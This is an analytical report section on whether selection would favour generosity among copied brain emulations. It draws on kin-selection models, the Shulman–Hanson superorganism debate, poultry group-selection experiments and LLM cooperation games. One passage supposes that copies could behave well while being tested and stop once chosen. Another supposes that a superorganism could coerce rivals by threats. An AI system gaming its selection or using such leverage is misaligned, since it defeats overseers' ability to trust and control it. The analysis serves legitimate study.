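Suppose a copy gives up 0.05 and another copy turns this into 0.08 of extra output, perhaps because it is learning a new job and can make good use of more computing time. With r = 1, rB is 0.08, which is more than 0.05, so competition favours the gift. If the copy gives the same 0.05 to an unrelated employer, r and rB are both 0, so competition works against the gift however well the employer uses the money, unless the employer spends it on more copies of the donor. Competition would also work against the same gift between human siblings, because r would be 0.5 and rB only 0.04.

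If half the members of a lineage make this gift to the other half each period, and the lineage spends everything it has left on new copies, it grows by 5.75% a period instead of the usual 5%. After 100 periods it has about twice as many copies as a lineage without gifts.

A lineage of copies gains nothing by sharing money if the recipient gets no more out of it than the donor would have. Hamilton notes that a one-for-one transfer between clones meets "zero counter-selection", so a lineage that only evens out its members' incomes neither gains nor loses.

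### The claim about pure altruism

Claynaff objected to Bostrom's suggestion in *Superintelligence 18*, arguing that evolution selects strongly against pure altruism, which claynaff defined as an act that benefits another at the expense of one's genetic interests. This claim is nearly true by definition, because any gift that satisfies Hamilton's rule serves the giver's genetic interests and so isn't pure altruism. The definition doesn't settle which of a copy's gifts would count as pure altruism.

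A lineage that gives earnings to an unrelated employer would, as claynaff says, lose ground wherever lineages pay for their own copies, though only slowly if the gift is small.

Selection favours a gift to a fellow copy if the recipient gains more than the donor loses. Claynaff's example of altruism that survives selection was rescuing a drowning nephew, whose relatedness to the rescuer (r) is a quarter. If the rescue is sure to succeed and both have the same prospects of having children, selection favours it only when the rescuer's chance of dying is below one in four. Fresh copies have an r of 1, so selection would favour a rescue at any risk short of certain death. A commenter told claynaff that working for one's own upload clan was "near-analogous to kin selection", which if anything understates the similarity.

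Claynaff's better point is that emulations would start with human feelings about relatives. Those feelings evolved in families whose members were rarely more than half related, so the first copies may care about one another less than competition would eventually favour.

Hamilton also warns that his model doesn't cover a new mutation, because the relatives of its first carrier may not have it. Similarly, if an experience at work made one copy generous, the copies that already existed wouldn't share the change, so its gifts to them would only cost it money. Copies made from it afterwards would share the change, and giving could spread among them.

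Copies that start identical become less related in this sense as they diverge. Suppose donors are rare outside the lineage, and each period 1% of the remaining donors within it stop being disposed to give. The r between two siblings is then 0.99 after one period, about 0.80 after 22 and about 0.62 after 47. By then, competition no longer favours a gift that takes 0.05 from the donor and adds 0.08 to the recipient, unless donors can tell which of their siblings have changed.

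### When relatives want the same places

Hamilton expected animals that stay near their birthplace to be especially generous, because their neighbours are mostly relatives. But a relative's extra offspring also stay nearby and compete with the helper's own. David Wilson and colleagues found that these two effects cancelled out in a computer simulation, and *Altruism in viscous populations* (Taylor, 1992) proved the same for a simple mathematical model.

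Taylor imagines many patches, each with room for N breeding females. In the simplest version, the females reproduce asexually. One of them helps the others at a small cost c to herself, and the help is worth b in total to the females on the patch, including her. They all have offspring and die. Each of the offspring stays on the patch with probability s or moves to a distant one, and all those on a patch then compete for its N places. The total effect on the helper's genes is

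W = −c + bR − s²(b − c)R

where R is the average relatedness between a female and the offspring born on her patch. The first two terms are Hamilton's rule. The third accounts for the places that the b − c extra offspring take from others. A fraction s of the extra offspring stay, and a fraction s of those they displace were born on the patch, so they are relatives too.

R itself depends on s, because neighbours are more closely related when fewer of them move. When Taylor put in the value at which R settles, s dropped out of the condition. Helping spreads only if

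b/N > c

The left side is the helper's own share of the benefit, so she should help only if she gets back more than she spends. She should treat her relatives exactly as she would strangers.

For example, suppose each patch has two places and 90% of offspring stay, so R is 0.84. Help that takes 0.05 from the helper and gives 0.08 in total seems to satisfy Hamilton's rule, because 0.84 × 0.08 is about 0.067, which is more than 0.05. But competition for places subtracts 0.020, so the total effect is −0.003.

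Unlike Taylor's females, copies know who their siblings are, so they needn't help everyone nearby. For a gift from one copy to another, the corresponding sum is rB − C − ar(B − C), where a is the fraction of displaced workers who belong to the same lineage. The table gives the result for the gift that turns 0.05 into 0.08, assuming that the supply of jobs or hardware is fixed and each new copy displaces an existing one.

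| Relatedness of the copies | Displaced workers are all outsiders | Half belong to the lineage | All belong to the lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh copies (r = 1) | +0.030 | +0.015 | 0 |
| After 22 periods of 1% drift (r = 0.8) | +0.014 | +0.002 | −0.010 |
| After 69 periods of 1% drift (r = 0.5) | −0.010 | −0.018 | −0.025 |

Whether gifts within a group of copies help the group grow may depend on whether its members are competing for hardware or for jobs. Almost any emulation can run on the same hardware, so a group that buys more of it mostly outbids emulations outside the group. A contract lawyer, however, competes for work with other contract lawyers. If copies of one person fill most of the profession, as Hanson thinks possible, each new copy takes work from another member of the group. Gifts within the group then don't help it grow, and a member that stops giving but still receives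 does better than the rest.

A growing economy weakens this effect. Taylor's companion paper, *Inclusive fitness in a homogeneous environment*, describes plants that drop their seeds nearby, and finds that neighbouring plants should compete as fiercely as strangers would. The exception is an "elastic" environment, which has room for extra offspring without displacing others. Copies have this room while factories are producing new hardware and new jobs are appearing, but Taylor adds that no place can stay elastic forever. A lineage that has filled its own profession could still gain from gifts if it used them to train copies for another.

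The timing of help also matters. In a variant of Taylor's model, each female has k offspring, which help one another just before they disperse. A helper then needs to get back only 1/k of the fitness she gives up. With ten offspring per female, a helper who gives up 0.05 needs to get back only 0.005. By the same logic, competition would favour generosity more among trainees about to leave for different trades than among colleagues who will keep competing for the same work.

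Biologists can also keep Hamilton's rule in its original form by changing how they measure r. According to *Genetic relatedness in viscous populations* (1994), the rule still gives the right answer if r compares the recipient with the helper's local competitors, not with the whole population. On this measure, r is zero between a copy and its siblings if it competes only with them.

### Shulman's case for superorganisms

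In his paper on software superorganisms, Shulman argues that competition would favour groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group, because such groups could produce more than self-concerned workers. In an Oxford talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010), he compared these superorganisms to multicellular life and to social insects. The cells of a body are an extreme case of helping between close relatives, since most of them die without leaving descendants outside the body.

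Shulman notes that people work much better at some times than at others. They get tired, distracted and bored, and produce nothing while asleep. An emulation could save its state regularly and find the moment at which it worked best. For each short task, it could start a copy from that moment and delete the copy afterwards, freeing the hardware for another fresh copy. For a longer job, one copy could learn what the job required and save a new state, and other copies started from that state would do the pieces. He thinks this might raise productivity severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. If it only doubled output, a copy that used to earn 1.10 would earn 2.20 at the same wage rates, and its surplus would rise from 0.10 to 1.20. But the method requires a huge number of deletions, which members of a superorganism would accept and self-concerned copies would try to escape.

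Shulman expects even more from experiments in training. A group could train thousands or millions of copies in different ways, use the best as the starting point for the next round, and delete the rest. Suppose the results of training vary with a standard deviation of 2% of output. The best of a thousand copies would produce about 6% more than average, and ten such rounds would raise output by roughly 80%, if each round produced as much variation as the last. Some of the training methods might work only on that particular brain, so rivals couldn't use them and the lineage that found them would keep its lead.

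A large lineage could again keep its rejected copies running, since ten rounds would leave only about 10,000 of them beside a million workers. Deleting them matters more to a small lineage, or to one that runs millions of experiments.

The same methods could produce loyal workers. A group could put copies through psychological tests and staged situations, and watch the software directly. Once it had found a state with the right motives, it could start any number of copies from that state, and they could cooperate without courts to enforce their promises.

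Loyal copies could also limit their own numbers, which would keep their wages high enough to repay the cost of developing them. Suppose each surgeon in a family of 100 earns 1.50, and one more surgeon would lower everyone's wage by 0.0075. The new copy would earn about 0.49 above its running cost, but the others would lose 0.75 in total. A surgeon who cares only about her own descendants would make the copy, because she loses only 0.0075 herself, but one who cares about the whole family would not, because the others would lose more than the new copy gains.

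Copies could come to care about their whole family even if their original ancestor cared only about her own future selves. Suppose A creates B and C and cares equally about both. If B could give up 0.05 to bring C 0.08, A would want B to do it, because her two successors together would be better off by 0.03. A self-centred B would refuse. A therefore has a reason to train B and C to care about each other, and Shulman expects her to do so. If this works, B will want its own copies to care about each other and about C's copies.

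However, whoever controls the saved state can choose whom the copies are loyal to. A critic of *The Age of Em* objected on Econlib that if emulations were as robot-like as the critic expected, they would belong to their human owners' teams and have no reason to form clans. An owner could use Shulman's methods to train workers who give everything to the owner, so the methods lead to giving within a lineage only if the lineage controls its own training.

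### How such groups would spread

Shulman expects competition in the labour market to drive out ordinary copies. At the usual costs, a superorganism that gets 20% more work out of each copy still breaks even when the pay for an ordinary copy's work drops to about 0.92. At that pay, ordinary copies can't afford their hardware. At these costs, any advantage of more than 10% would eventually price them out.

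A government could forbid mass deletion, but Shulman thinks other countries might then overtake it. He believes an economy of emulations might double every few weeks or faster. Suppose two countries start with equal economies, and the one that allows superorganisms doubles its economy every four weeks while the one that forbids them takes five. After a year, the first economy is about six times as large. Other governments might drop their rules to keep up, or the leading country might impose its own.

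Slower growth would give governments much more time to negotiate. In Hanson's growth model, output grows 45% a year, so it doubles in a little under two years. If the stricter country again took a quarter longer to double, it would take about 24 years to fall behind by the same factor of six.

Shulman also considers war between two powers, either of which could destroy the other by striking first but would lose 90% of its own population to retaliation. Self-concerned individuals on the attacking side would each face a 90% chance of death. A superorganism could treat the loss like its everyday deletions and make new copies once it had built new hardware. Its rivals would know this, so it could probably get its way by threatening them.

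### Hanson's answer

Hanson replied in October 2011 with a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He argued that property rights, contracts and trade could cheaply secure most of the gains that Shulman described. Farmers have long faced starvation if they couldn't get enough food from their land, and more efficient farmers have often displaced less efficient ones. Resources moved to better users without any farmer being devoted to the others.

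Copies have an advantage over farmers, because the original can agree to the terms of a copy's life before the copy exists. A copy might start with enough money for one day of computing time, on the understanding that its life ends when it can no longer pay. An investor could offer a fresh copy the same deal every day. Hanson also expects most copies to be short-lived, so he and Shulman disagree mainly about what would make copies put up with deletion.

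Hanson accepts that competition would favour people who take such deals peacefully, but he thinks this would require much less selection than finding people devoted to a superorganism. As with donors, an investor selecting for the rarer trait would have to accept less able workers. Shulman could reply that a lineage would train its best worker to be devoted rather than look for someone naturally devoted. The contracts could also fail because an egoist who readily agrees to one may become a copy that later fights eviction.

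Hanson's other main argument is that keeping values the same across a group would take a lot of resources. In his reading, Shulman assumes that a mind keeps its values in something like a small file, which a group could easily install in every member. Hanson doubts that anyone could separate a large mind's values from the rest of it so easily. As copies adapt to different circumstances, their values may change along with their skills, and finding and correcting every difference could take a lot of work.

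He also thinks that evolution and culture have already pushed people a long way towards team loyalty. If people could be a little more loyal without losing anything else, they probably would be by now. Pushing a human mind closer to total devotion might therefore damage other traits, such as mental agility. This is plausible but not decisive, because evolution has never acted on minds that work among a million copies of themselves.

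Shared values may also help cooperation less than Shulman hopes. Hanson points out that people with identical values can still coordinate badly. A million copies who all want their family to prosper may disagree about how to achieve that, or not know what the others are doing. A reader of Hanson's post added that shared values don't help a group whose members all believe that the individual comes first.

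Finally, Hanson objects to the scale of Shulman's conclusion. Successful organisations demand a lot of loyalty within small units and much less across large ones. Members of a team within a firm have more in common than members of a nation do. Hanson agrees that all workers in one line of work may be copies of a single well-trained emulation, and that these copies would cooperate somewhat more easily. If shared values became easier to achieve, he would expect groups that share them to grow, but not until one of them filled the world.

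Other people might also resist such groups. In *Cooperate or Specialize*, Hanson argues that industrial societies gave up the advantages of strong family clans because clans discouraged people from moving, changing jobs and dealing fairly with outsiders. He expects societies of emulations to be wary of copy clans for similar reasons. For example, a client might avoid a law firm whose lawyers would all sacrifice her interests for their family's.

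Loyalty to teammates, as suggested in *The Age of Em*, fits this picture better. Hanson expects employers usually to copy whole teams together. If an engineer's colleagues are copied with her every time, her helpfulness to them can spread by making the team worth copying, even though none of them was copied from the same person as she was.

### Keeping copies loyal

Value drift is a problem for any group that relies on devotion. Under Shulman's proposal, each copy accepts deletion after a limited time, before its values can change, and a fresh copy from the same saved state takes over. He imagines armies, bureaucracies and police forces run this way, with perhaps one loyal copy watching every other resident. Such a force could protect a liberal constitution or make a tyranny permanent. Rival groups could also enforce a treaty through joint inspection teams. If the teams regularly returned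 to their saved states, neither side would need to fear that the other would use what the inspectors had seen.

Resetting works well against drift. If 1% of the remaining donors change each period and the lineage resets every ten periods, never more than about 10% have changed.

But a copy that goes back to a saved state also forgets what it has learned. Suppose each fresh copy spends one period catching up and produces nothing. Resetting every ten periods then costs a tenth of the wage, or 0.11 per period, which is more than the surplus. Resetting every 47 periods, when the gift in the earlier example stops being profitable, costs about 0.023 per copy per period, while the gifts bring in at most 0.015 per copy. Small gifts between copies therefore wouldn't justify resetting, though a doubling of output from peak-state work easily would.

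An upload that does short tasks can restart from the same saved state each time because it has little to catch up on. A security guard can start every shift from the same well-rested state, but a lawyer in the middle of a long case would lose what she had learned about it. Her group could save a new state that includes this knowledge, but that state would also include any change in her loyalties, so the group would have to test her again.

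Contracts work better than Shulman's groups when copies' values change over a long job, because a copy that no longer cares about its siblings still owes rent, interest and any licence fee. Hanson's contracts therefore have the advantage if jobs require years of accumulated knowledge and people change a good deal in the process, while Shulman's groups have it if most work comes in brief, repeatable pieces or if values hardly change with experience.

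### Theft, specialised jobs and weak courts

Copies devoted to one another have little reason to steal from one another. Hanson grants this, but points out that they would still need protection from other lineages, which might steal their property or enslave stolen copies. He thinks that once a legal system exists to prevent that, applying the same rules within a lineage would cost little.

Devotion to the group might help against thieves who rely on threats. A stolen copy that is ready to die for its group has less to fear from deletion than an egoist, though a thief could still threaten it with pain. But resetting would help the thief. A worker who starts every shift from the same saved state expects to remember nothing of the day before, so a thief who recreated her usual office might get a day's loyal work out of her without her noticing anything wrong.

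Hanson's criticism about specialised jobs applies mainly to a group that runs many short-lived copies of a single version. Copies assigned to different jobs learn different things, and people may not know how to merge their minds afterwards. The version that does best on average may do worse in each job than a specialist. Hanson also expects such a group to produce fewer new ideas, since it throws away most of what its copies learn.

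A superorganism could instead keep a separate saved state for each trade, since Shulman's definition requires only that members be willing to sacrifice themselves. It would then have to test each version's loyalty. If testing costs 200,000 per version, interest at 5% comes to 0.01 per copy per period when a version has a million copies, but 10 when it has a thousand. Testing for loyalty is therefore affordable in trades that employ huge numbers of identical workers, but much too expensive in small ones.

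Weak courts help Shulman's case most, because Hanson's solution relies on existing courts and is cheap only where they work. If enforcing contracts costs 0.03 per copy per period, devotion is slightly cheaper than contracts when it lowers output by 2%, or 0.022, but more expensive when it lowers output by 5%, or 0.055. Shulman also mentions forms of cooperation that courts may be unable to enforce at all, such as political action and protecting trained minds from piracy.

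Governments might even keep courts out of a lineage's affairs. One participant in the *Superintelligence 18* discussion suggested that the law treat a person and all their copies as one unit, with a single vote and shared responsibility for crimes, and let the unit govern itself. The copies would then have to depend on one another's goodwill. Another participant asked how the law would protect a copy from abuse if the others could legally delete it, and how much a copy would have to change before it was allowed to leave. The first participant proposed a yearly quota for departures that would grow with the economy. Copies whose values had drifted would probably apply first, and those who missed the quota would have to stay with a group they no longer cared about or wait in suspended animation.

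## What selection experiments show

Nobody has a population of emulations to experiment on, so the nearest evidence comes from breeding experiments on farm animals that live together and from games between AI agents.

Generous behaviour in these experiments can have different causes. An agent may give expecting nothing back. It may give because others will see the gift and reward it, which an egoist would do too. Or it may only refrain from harming others, because the experimenter removes agents that do harm. The donors Bostrom had in mind expect no repayment, so evidence that selection favours repaid gifts or restraint doesn't show that it would favour such donors.

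### Breeding hens by the cage

Egg farmers often keep several hens in one cage, where they may peck one another to death. The usual remedy is to trim their beaks, which is painful. The geneticist William Muir tried to breed hens that didn't need trimming. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes an experiment he began in 1982, in which he housed hens with the same father together in a cage and kept or rejected each family as a whole.

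In the second generation, 68% of the hens in shared cages died within a year. By the sixth, 8.8% did, about the same as the 9.1% among unselected hens that Muir kept alone. Yearly egg production per hen housed rose from 91 to 237.

Most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer. Average survival rose from 169 days to 348, while the laying rate rose from 52 eggs per hundred days to 68. At the old laying rate, longer survival alone would have raised output to about 181 eggs per hen. So the breeding mainly removed a harm, and no hen gave anything to another.

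Breeding from the best individual layers can lower total egg production. Suppose a gene makes a hen drive others away from the food, so that she lays 10 more eggs a year and each of her eight cage mates lays 3 fewer. The cage loses 14 eggs a year for each hen with the gene, but a breeder who picks the best layer in each cage will tend to pick those hens.

A bully's advantage depends on who shares her cage, because she also suffers from any cage mates that carry the same gene. Among unrelated hens, she lays 10 more eggs than a hen without the gene. Among half-sisters, whose relatedness is a quarter, she loses about 6 eggs to her sisters' bullying and still lays 4 more. Among clones, every hen in the cage is a bully, and each lays 14 fewer eggs than a hen in a peaceful cage. Muir says in Prosocial World's *When the Strong Outbreed the Weak* (2016), an interview with the biologist David Sloan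 Wilson, that among clones, selecting the best individuals is the same as selecting the best groups.

This matters to an investor deciding which lawyer to copy. If the investor tries out one copy each of nine lawyers in the same office and picks the highest earner, they may pick someone who takes credit for colleagues' work, and might discover this only after filling an office with her copies. The investor could avoid this by testing each lawyer in a team of her own copies.

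### What individual selection did

Popular accounts of Muir's work usually include a second line of hens, bred from the best layer in each cage. In Wilson's version, six of the nine hens in a cage from this line had been killed, and the other three had plucked each other bare. In his own summary of the 1996 experiment, Muir mentions an unselected control but no such line.

*Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* (Muir, Cheng and Croney, 2014) describes a later comparison that is better evidence. It compares Muir's hens with commercial hens from the same original stock, which a company had continued to select for individual output in single cages. The commercial hens laid more than Muir's when kept alone. But when researchers put twelve hens in a cage, 89% of the commercial hens had died by 58 weeks of age, compared with 54% of unselected hens and 20% of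 Muir's. Farmers would lose fewer, because they trim beaks and dim the lights, and the researchers did neither. The two breeding programmes may also have differed in ways other than how they selected hens.

Experiments with Japanese quail are better controlled. In *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013) selected two lines for weight by the same method and varied only who lived together. Weight responded to selection about ten times as strongly in birds housed with relatives as in birds housed at random, and 6.6% of the birds housed with relatives died, compared with 8.5% of the others. *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* summarises an earlier quail experiment that compared two ways of scoring birds. Selecting only for a bird's effect on its own growth produced no weight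 gain after 23 rounds, and more deaths. When the breeders also counted a bird's effect on its cage mates, the birds got heavier.

These results are strong evidence that the unit a breeder selects can determine whether harm or restraint spreads. They are much weaker evidence about gifts to an owner, because the farmer already takes every egg. An investor who can likewise collect the whole surplus doesn't need workers who donate it, but would still gain from workers who don't sabotage one another.

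Restraint towards cage mates doesn't help against outsiders either. Muir told Wilson that a pig-breeding company, Newsham Hybrids, used group selection very successfully until new owners got rid of the pigs, calling them "a bunch of pacifists" that lost fights when mixed with other breeds. A lineage of gentle copies might also lose out in an office full of other people's copies, unless its members could tell which copies to be gentle with.

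Muir is wary of applying his results to people. He told the magazine Purdue Alumnus, in *Down with the Pecking Order*, that he can speak only about genetics, whereas human culture evolves by learning. Emulations would also know that someone was selecting them, so unlike hens, they could behave well during the test and stop once they had been chosen.

### A game about giving

Software agents can at least be told the selection rule. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) used large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, as its agents. The models are now long out of date, but the design is still the closest to this report's question.

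Twelve agents, all running on the same model, start with 10 units each. In every round they form pairs, and one agent in each pair can give the other any part of what it has. The recipient gets twice what the donor gives up. Donors and recipients swap roles in the next round, but no two agents meet twice, so a recipient can't give anything back to its donor. After twelve rounds, the richer half of the agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then write their own strategies, and the game repeats for ten generations.

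Agents finish with 10 units each if nobody gives, and with an average of 30,720 if everyone always gives everything. But an agent survives by being richer than the others. If eleven agents give half of what they have to anyone they meet and one never gives, that one finishes with roughly twice as much as the others and survives. Selection therefore works against unconditional giving in this game.

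*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), which adds public gossip to a similar game, explains that when no pair meets twice, a self-interested agent will give only if the community treats givers better. Vallinder and Hughes let donors reward givers by showing each donor part of the recipient's record. The donor saw what share the recipient had given away in the previous round, what share the recipient's partner in that round had given in the round before, and so on for up to three rounds. This could help a donor tell a miser from an agent that had merely refused to help a miser.

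The three models behaved very differently. With Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, giving became established in three of the five runs. The first generation gave away an average of between 50% and 54% in those three runs, and 44% and 47% in the other two. With Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, giving sometimes increased and then collapsed. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the agents' average wealth fell over the generations in all five runs.

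One agent from Claude's tenth generation gave 62% in the first round. After that, it gave about 80% or more to a recipient that had just given 80%, but only 25% to one that had given nothing. When Vallinder and Hughes showed donors only the recipient's last gift, giving increased less with Claude and no longer increased with Gemini. Both results suggest that giving depended partly on reputation.

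But selection may have done less than it seems. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. This alone could raise or lower average giving, even if generous agents were no more likely to survive. Selection favoured the more generous agents in only six generations of the best Claude run and two of the best GPT-4o run. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged that they hadn't ruled out this explanation. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) addresses this by adding a condition without selection. It also hides the market's rules from the agents so that they can't plan around them.

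A copied worker would inherit a whole character, while these agents inherited a few lines of advice that they were free to rewrite. The survival rule also reverses the one Bostrom imagined, because it rewards agents for what they have left rather than what they hand over. A closer test would let agents give units to an owner, who would then copy the strategies that gave the most. In Vallinder and Hughes's game, a gift to an owner or any other outsider would only have made the giver poorer.

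### Newer models under different rules

Later experiments have used different games as well as different models. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. In their version, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2, the same ratio as in the donor game. The researchers told every model to maximise its own points.

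The researchers ran each game unchanged and then with rules that might support cooperation, such as repeated meetings, reputation or binding contracts. They simulated selection by repeatedly increasing the population share of models that scored above average. In the table, 0% means the players did as badly as if nobody had cooperated, and 100% means they did as well as if everybody had.

| Rules of the game | Average result before selection | After selection |
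|---|---|---|
| One meeting, no further rules | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated meetings with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| New partners, who see each other's recent choices | 32% | Not simulated |
| New partners, who also see the choices of earlier partners | 23% | Not simulated |
| A mediator to whom players can hand their decision | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts that pay players for their choices | 80% | 100% |

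Selection increased whatever behaviour the rules rewarded. Without additional rules, the newer models almost never cooperated. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in three of the four games, and selection eliminated it. Its cooperation may not have been generosity, since its explanations sometimes described choosing at random to stay unpredictable.

*Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) tested three small models. Two kept cooperating only when they met the same partners repeatedly and their group was competing with others. The third cooperated more readily, perhaps because it understood the game less well. A careless experimenter could mistake such confusion for unconditional giving.

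The figures for contracts support Hanson's view that copies could get most of the benefits of cooperation without being devoted to one another. But the game enforces every contract perfectly and at no cost, and Shulman's supporters would doubt that this is possible in practice.

Reputation was surprisingly bad at sustaining cooperation. The models were less likely to cooperate with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no record. People seem to behave differently. Tewolde and colleagues cite an experiment suggesting that people give more when a third party would reward them than when the recipient would. If so, emulations might sustain gifts to strangers through reputation where these models failed to, though the gifts would stop if nobody was watching.

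### Agents told that they face copies of themselves

None of this tests whether copies treat each other as special. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) told models they were playing against themselves. In each of 20 rounds, every player received 10 points and could put any number of them into a shared pool. The researchers multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally. With two players, a player gets back only 0.8 points for each point it contributes, but if both contribute everything, each gets 16 points instead of 10.

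In the first two studies, the researchers lied when they told a model it was playing a copy of itself. It was really playing a different model. In the first study, most models became less generous towards a supposed copy if they had been told to pursue the common good, and more generous if they had been told to be selfish. The difference was as large as 4 points out of 10. After the researchers reworded the instructions and stopped reminding the models whom they were playing, the effects were smaller and followed a different pattern.

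Only the third study used real copies, with four in each game. When Claude Sonnet 4 was instructed to pursue the common good, it contributed up to 2.5 points more if it knew that the others were copies. When it was instructed to be selfish, knowing this made no significant difference. Only 7 of the 12 comparisons were statistically significant, so the models did not reliably favour their copies.

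Researchers found a larger effect when they told the models how alike they were. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave nine models a similarity score before a single prisoner's dilemma. Six never cooperated at 0% similarity and always did at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, did not cooperate at any score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity and not at all above that.

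The six models could have cooperated without caring about the other player. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. If both players are certain to make the same choice, each gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. If the other player will make the same choice with probability b and otherwise defect, a player gets 2b on average by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so cooperating is better when b is above one half.

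This reasoning is controversial because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. Many philosophers and economists would say a player should still defect, and some of the models' explanations took the same view. But overall the explanations fit the reasoning for cooperating well, since most mentioned the player's own score and hardly any mentioned the welfare of both players. They are weak evidence, though, because a model's explanation may not match what produced its choice.

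Cooperation may depend more on shared reasoning than on shared identity. Kundu and colleagues cite another 2026 experiment, in which cooperation depended on whether agents expected the other player to reach the same conclusion, not on whether it was the same model. Gemini and Claude were also easy to mislead, responding even to similarity scores that were random noise. If emulations were as trusting, a stranger could get favours from a lawyer's copy by claiming to think like her.

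Similarity can also make coordination harder. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), the information that the other player was a copy helped models when both had to make the same choice, but tended to hurt when they had to take different roles, because both chose the same one. Human copies would have this problem as soon as they had to divide up work. They could solve it by drawing lots or talking to each other, which the models in this experiment couldn't do.

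These results suggest that egoist copies might cooperate more than their values imply, at least while they are still very similar and face the same choice. Gifts are different because the giver and the recipient are in different positions. Suppose an egoist copy has 0.05 to spare that would be worth 0.08 to another copy. Even if she is sure the other would give it to her if their positions were reversed, she gains nothing by giving it today. She might give if they expected to swap places regularly, since each would then receive 0.08 for every 0.05 she gave. She has no such reason to give to an owner who only ever receives.
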